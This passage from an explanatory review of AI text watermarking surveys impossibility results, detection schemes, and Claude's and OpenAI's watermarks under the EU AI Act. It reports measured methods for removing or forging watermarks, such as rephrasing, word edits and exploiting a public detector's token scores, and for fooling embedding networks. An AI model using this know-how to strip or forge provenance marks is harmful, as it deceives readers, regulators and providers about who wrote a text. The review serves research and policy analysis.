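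The evidence on quality checking is more damaging to the attack. Human judges compared altered texts with their originals 795 times and preferred the original in 441 cases. The best automated checker, a version of GPT-4o trained on some of these judgments, scored 77.4% on F1, a measure that penalizes both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. It was too expensive for long attacks, so Harel-Canada and colleagues used a cheaper checker that scored 69.8%.

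They calculate that if 71% of a checker's approvals are correct, the chance that at least one of ten approvals is wrong is over 96%. This calculation treats the errors as independent and overstates the harm to the final text, since later changes can repair earlier damage.

On average, the attacks brought 26.1% of texts down to a detector score typical of unwatermarked writing. The figure rises to 36.4% if the attacker can pick the lowest-scoring version produced during the attack, which a public detector would make possible. Ten volunteers reviewed 289 of the successfully attacked texts and judged 117 to be at least as good as the originals. Adjusting for these judgments, Harel-Canada and colleagues estimate that the attacks removed the watermark without loss of quality in 10.5% of texts.

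That average covers 21 combinations of scheme and type of change, including several that almost never worked and that a real attacker would avoid. The most successful combination reached 48.6% after human review, though the volunteers saw only 20 of its texts.

Adaptive was the hardest watermark to remove, but it also damaged the text the most. Its outputs averaged 16 grammatical errors, compared with fewer than 4 for ordinary Llama output, and some contained random capital letters. Some of these errors occurred because the cap on text length cut answers off mid-sentence. A watermark that damages the text is not a counterexample to the theorem, which concerns removal without loss of quality.

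### Are good answers connected?

Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that a series of acceptable changes can turn any good answer into any other. They imagine a request for a story, with *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* as two good responses. Turning the first into the second in small steps would produce muddled mixtures that a strict quality check would reject. The good answers might therefore fall into separate groups. The researchers suggest that larger changes, or temporary drops in quality, could make it possible to move between them.

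The protection these islands offer depends on where the watermark is. An attacker who could not leave *Star Wars* could not remove a watermark hidden in the plot. A green-list watermark is in the wording, and the same plot can be worded in a vast number of ways. The theorem requires all good answers to be connected because it covers every conceivable watermark, but removing a particular watermark may require far fewer connections.

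These experiments do not affect the theorem, which states only what follows if its assumptions hold. Harel-Canada and colleagues showed that, for ordinary prose, the assumptions did not hold with the tools and numbers of steps they tried. They acknowledge that they tested only three schemes with a small group of judges, and that better checkers could make long attacks viable. For program code, where an attacker can apply fixed rules that preserve what the program does, *Disappearing Ink* (2025) estimates that a similar random walk usually takes less computation than generating the code.

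Zhang and colleagues expect progress in AI to favour attackers, because better models make better judges and editors. In their thought experiment, a prompt has N good answers and the user adds a mathematical condition that only one in N would meet. A model that could obey the condition would have about one answer left, which leaves no room for a watermark. In 2023, models could not reliably evaluate even simple conditions of this kind.

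### Ordinary paraphrase

The theorem concerns an attacker who carries out a long random walk and does not have to preserve the meaning, so whether simply asking another model to reword a text removes the watermark is a separate question. *Reliability of Watermarks for LLMs* reports that watermarks remained detectable after people or models paraphrased the text, provided the detector saw enough tokens. Paraphrases tend to reuse short strings from the original, and the evidence adds up over a long document.

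In *Fragile by Design*, Falahati and Golab proved a different impossibility result, for attackers who preserve the text's meaning. Under idealised conditions, no watermark can be both imperceptible and robust to paraphrase. As with the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, how far this applies in practice depends on how closely real tools match those conditions.

### What weak robustness concedes

Fairoze and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason to focus on reliable detection "as a first step". Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers limited to certain changes, so the theorem does not conflict with a guarantee that depends on an unbroken run of tokens.

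A student or propagandist has no reason to leave such a run intact. Zhang and colleagues write that weak watermarks "will not foil a determined attacker", and Fairoze and colleagues accept this limit by aiming only for weak robustness. A weak watermark can still help keep machine-written text out of training data, trace exact copies or make cheating less convenient.

The theorem does not explain why the public-key scheme is so much more fragile than green lists, which are also weak watermarks by this definition. An attacker on the public-key scheme has to change only one word in each pair, so they need no long random walk and can judge the quality of the result by reading it. The doubts that Harel-Canada and colleagues raise about mixing and automated quality checks therefore do not make the scheme any safer.

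## Attempts to make detection both public and robust

Public detection can make a watermark less robust for two reasons. One is the use of signatures, which verify only if the detector recovers all of their several hundred bits exactly. In Fairoze and coauthors' text scheme, changing one word can therefore make detection fail, whereas a statistical detector needs only more matches than chance would produce.

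Public detection is also hard to make robust because attackers can use any public detector to check whether an edit helped. Better error correction would help signatures survive edits, but attackers could still test their changes this way.

### Codes that look random

Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn addressed the problem of exact recovery in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024). An ordinary error-correcting code has regularities that anyone can spot, so Fairoze and coauthors had to mask theirs with a hash. No efficient method can find the regularities in a pseudorandom code without a secret key.

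In Christ and Gunn's construction, the key is a list of parity checks. Each check names a few positions in a string of bits. In a codeword, the bits at those positions usually add up to an even number, while in a random string they do so half the time. The detector counts the checks that hold. If errors have flipped each bit with probability p, a check on t positions holds with probability

(1 + (1 − 2p)^t) / 2

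With 10% errors and ten positions per check, each check has a 55.4% chance of holding. Out of 10,000 checks, about 5,537 would hold, compared with 5,000 expected by chance. If the checks are independent, that difference is nearly 11 standard deviations. At the same error rate, a signature protected by a code that corrects two errors could not be recovered.

The watermarking software biases the model's output bits towards the codeword wherever the next bit is uncertain. The watermark is undetectable without the key and survives cropping and a constant fraction of random substitutions and deletions. Predictable passages act like errors because their bits match the codeword only by chance, so the text needs consistent entropy throughout.

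Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra proved in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) that a watermark can survive a constant fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even if an attacker chooses the edits rather than making them at random. Each symbol in their code points to a position in an underlying codeword, so deleting a token does not misalign the later ones. Their proof requires enough entropy in the text and a vocabulary that grows with the security level.

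Neither scheme makes detection public. Christ and Gunn offer a public-key version, but its public key is used to embed the watermark, and detecting it requires the secret key.

A stronger error-correcting code could preserve the signature through editing, but the signed message would also have to survive. In Fairoze and coauthors' text scheme, that message is an exact block of words.

### Signing an embedding

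Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, looked for a message to sign that survives edits to an image. They chose the image's embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar images get similar lists.

The software computes the embedding e, signs it, and hides e and the signature in the image with an existing robust watermark. The detector extracts them and checks the signature with the public key. It then computes a new embedding from the received image and compares it with e. Cropping an image changes its pixels but may barely change its embedding, so the image can still pass.

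The watermark must have room for everything the software hides:

c ≥ δ + n

Here c is the watermark's capacity in bits, δ is the length of the signature, and n is the length of the embedding. The embedding must also tolerate the small changes that the watermark makes. Fairoze and colleagues prove that if these conditions hold, the combined scheme survives every change that both the watermark and the embedding survive.

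Current tools do not meet the capacity condition. At the usual security level, the shortest signature considered has 384 bits, compared with 512 for a more common type and 3,072 for RSA. The image watermark TrustMark holds about 200 bits before errors become significant, so the signature alone needs almost twice the available space.

Fairoze and colleagues nevertheless expect that the capacity problem can be solved. An operator could store the signature and embedding in a database and hide only a reference to them in the image, although detection would then fail whenever the database was offline. Alternatively, the operator could use a network that gives exactly the same short output for similar images. The detector could recompute that output, so the image would have to carry only the signature.

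Fairoze and colleagues consider the embedding network the main barrier. Public detection requires the operator to publish the network, and an attacker can then calculate which tiny changes to an image will move its embedding. The researchers tested several networks on pairs of images, some made up of an original and an edited copy, others of unrelated pictures. They measured AUC, the probability that a network rates a random matching pair as more similar than a random unrelated pair. Guessing would score 0.5. One network, SSCD, scored 0.986 on clean images but 0.057 after an attack that changed each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 255, which means it rated the unrelated pair as more similar in about 94% of comparisons.

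Such an attack can make a genuine image fail the comparison, or make an unrelated image match a signed embedding so that a forger could reuse the signature. DINOv2, the best network on clean images, resisted somewhat better, and Fairoze and colleagues found a weak tendency for stronger networks to be harder to fool. However, they used only a baseline attack, and they expect attacks designed for a particular network to do more damage. Researchers had already found ways to make different images match in NeuralHash, soon after Apple put that image-matching network on users' devices in 2021.

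The scheme would be harder to apply to text, which has much less room for hidden data. At two bits per 16-character block, every extra 100 bits would add 800 characters to the text scheme's already long signatures. Fairoze and colleagues name audio and video as other suitable media, but not text.

In the 2026 dissertation, Fairoze still concludes that an image watermark can in theory be both public and robust, but that the embedding models it needs are "infeasible to instantiate with current machine learning capabilities". The dissertation describes the text scheme for language models as publicly detectable and unforgeable, without calling it robust.

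### How much a public detector helps an attacker

A statistical watermark doesn't require exact recovery, but attackers could still exploit feedback from its detector. In October 2026, Milis and colleagues measured how much harm this feedback could do. They used the open model Qwen2.5-7B to generate answers to 1,000 questions, averaging about 360 tokens per answer, and set the detector to flag about one in 1,000 unwatermarked texts. To test forgery, they tried to add the watermark to answers written by people.

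They compared attackers with no detector, attackers with a detector that returned only yes or no, and attackers with a detector that returned a score for every token. The table gives success rates for two schemes with a single, fully published key. Gumbel-max chooses tokens by the same rule as the strongest variant from Kuditipudi and colleagues, but derives its random numbers from the preceding tokens.

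| Attack | Scheme | No detector | Yes/no answer | Token scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | Green lists | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100% |
| Removal by rephrasing | Gumbel-max | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by changing 10% of words | Green lists | 8.6% | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Removal by changing 10% of words | Gumbel-max | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | Green lists | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |
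| Forgery by rephrasing | Gumbel-max | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Forgery by changing 10% of words | Green lists | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Forgery by changing 10% of words | Gumbel-max | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |

Access to a yes/no detector made little difference to forgery and raised the rate of removal by rephrasing by 6 to 11 percentage points. It mainly helped the attacker know when to stop, which left the text slightly closer to the original. Access to token scores made forgery practical for the first time. A detector that reports a p-value reveals almost as much, because an attacker can estimate each token's contribution from changes in the p-value.

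Removal was already easy without any detector. In most cases, asking a smaller model once to rephrase the text was enough, without the long random walk that the impossibility theorem requires. Milis and colleagues measured damage through automated comparisons with the original, so these rates do not show how often the rephrased text was as good. Harel-Canada and colleagues found a much lower success rate when they took human judgments of quality into account.

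### Publishing half of the watermark

Milis and colleagues propose that a provider publish only half of the signal. They build on TextSeal, Meta's watermark that uses two keys. The software picks one of the keys at random with equal probability each time it chooses a token, and uses that key to make the selection. The public detector uses one key. The provider keeps the other and runs a private detector that combines the scores from both keys.

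Halving the signal makes public detection weaker. On untouched watermarked texts, the public detector missed 9.0%, while the private one missed 1.7%.

The provider can also compare the two scores to look for tampering. Because the software chose between the keys at random, neither key should have an advantage in an untouched text. An attacker guided by the public detector mostly moves the public score. The test adds up the differences between the scores over all n tokens:

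T = Σ (public score − private score)

A large positive T suggests forgery, and a large negative T suggests removal. To decide what counts as large, the software randomly flips the signs of the differences, adds them up again, and repeats this 50,000 times. If fewer than about one in 1,000 of these totals are as extreme as T, the provider treats the text as tampered with. The provider tests for forgery if the private detector flags the text, and for removal if it doesn't. The test wrongly reported forgery in 0.17% of 5,992 untouched watermarked texts.

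This caught most forgeries by attackers who considered only the public detector. Milis and colleagues then tested attackers who knew about the private checks and tried to push the public score far enough, but not too far. When attackers used token scores from the public half, forgeries that changed up to 20% of the words passed both private checks up to 44.7% of the time. Forgeries made by rephrasing passed at most 5.9% of the time.

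A rough calculation suggests why the success rate is close to one half. Let a and b be the public and private scores, each measured in standard deviations above chance. The combined score is then (a + b)/√2 and the imbalance is (a − b)/√2. To pass, a forgery must have a combined score above some threshold and an imbalance below the same threshold. Both conditions can hold only if b is positive, which is true by chance of about half of human texts.

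If this is right, a provider that suspected a forgery could check only the private score, which the word edits did not change. This check would catch nearly all such forgeries, but would fail to confirm about as many genuine texts as the public detector misses.

When attackers used token scores carefully, their success at removing the watermark by rephrasing rose from 80.7% to 98.7%. An attacker with no detector could reach 93.3%, with similar distortion, by letting the rephrasing model choose words more freely. When the public detector answered only yes or no, careful attackers did about as well as those with no detector.

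Two kinds of forgery do not depend on the public detector. In the first, an attacker tries to learn the watermark from a large collection of the provider's output. This attack forged most texts without creating an imbalance between the keys when each choice depended on the two preceding tokens, but succeeded at most 3% of the time when it depended on three. In the second, an attacker changes a few words in a genuine watermarked text, such as a name in an accusation. A robust watermark survives such edits by design. Puccetti's study for the European Commission, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), found that current marks that survive editing are open to forgery, while those that nobody can forge are easy to remove.

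Even with split keys, a successful forgery passes the public detector, and only the provider can run the test that might expose it. This reliance on the provider brings back the conflict of interest that Fairoze and coauthors wanted to avoid. Milis and colleagues do not claim that their scheme is unforgeable.

### Detectors in use

Claude, Anthropic's language model, carries a secret-key watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) identifies it as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. SynthID-Text in effect draws many candidate tokens from the model and runs a knockout tournament among them. In each round, a keyed function of the preceding tokens assigns every candidate a 0 or a 1. The candidate with the higher number wins, and chance breaks ties. The tokens in the finished text therefore tend to have more 1s than chance would give, and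 a detector with the key can count them. Averaged over keys, each token keeps its original probability.

The result is a likelihood that Claude was involved. It cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. A translation by Claude also carries the watermark, even if a person wrote the original. Anthropic expects the watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, and gives no error rates.

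Anthropic promised a detection service in August 2026, and as of early December its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the service as a private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access, as can some companies that have to check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access. For now, most people cannot test a text for the watermark, as Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

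By contrast, anyone can use a free Anthropic tool to check a supported image file for Content Credentials, a digitally signed record in the file's metadata. This detection is public but fragile, because taking a screenshot is enough to lose the record.

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public tool for checking images and audio, but access to the company's text detector starts with researchers, according to its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the text detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%, but only 17% after a quarter of the words change.

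Both companies introduced text watermarks because of the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required providers to mark generated content in a way that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in final form in June, sets out how providers who sign it can comply. About 190 organisations had signed by August, according to Anthropic.

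The Code requires an imperceptible watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Signatories must offer a detector, normally free of charge, and open it to the general public if the public may encounter the content. But they may restrict detectors for text watermarks to verified experts, because the results may be unreliable or misleading. Claude's private preview fits within this exception, which lasts only until more reliable and robust methods become the state of the art.

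The evidence from Milis and colleagues bears on security but does not settle the Code's concern about misleading results. Their public detector would still miss many edited texts, and a reader could take a negative result as proof of human authorship. Their findings also give a reason for caution about the Code's provision letting detectors report which parts of a text AI generated or changed, because detailed scores made forgery practical in the experiments. The Code suggests limiting such detail mainly to avoid confusing people.

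Some of the Code's rules address the problems that led Fairoze and coauthors to propose public keys. A detection service must delete a submitted text immediately after checking it, and the European Commission encourages methods that do not require users to upload readable text. Users can also request a digitally signed copy of the result, with a timestamp and a hash of the text. The signature proves what the provider's detector reported but not that the report was correct.

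By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together. They can do this through a common method of access, a shared detection service, or a publicly readable signpost in the content that indicates which provider's detector to use.
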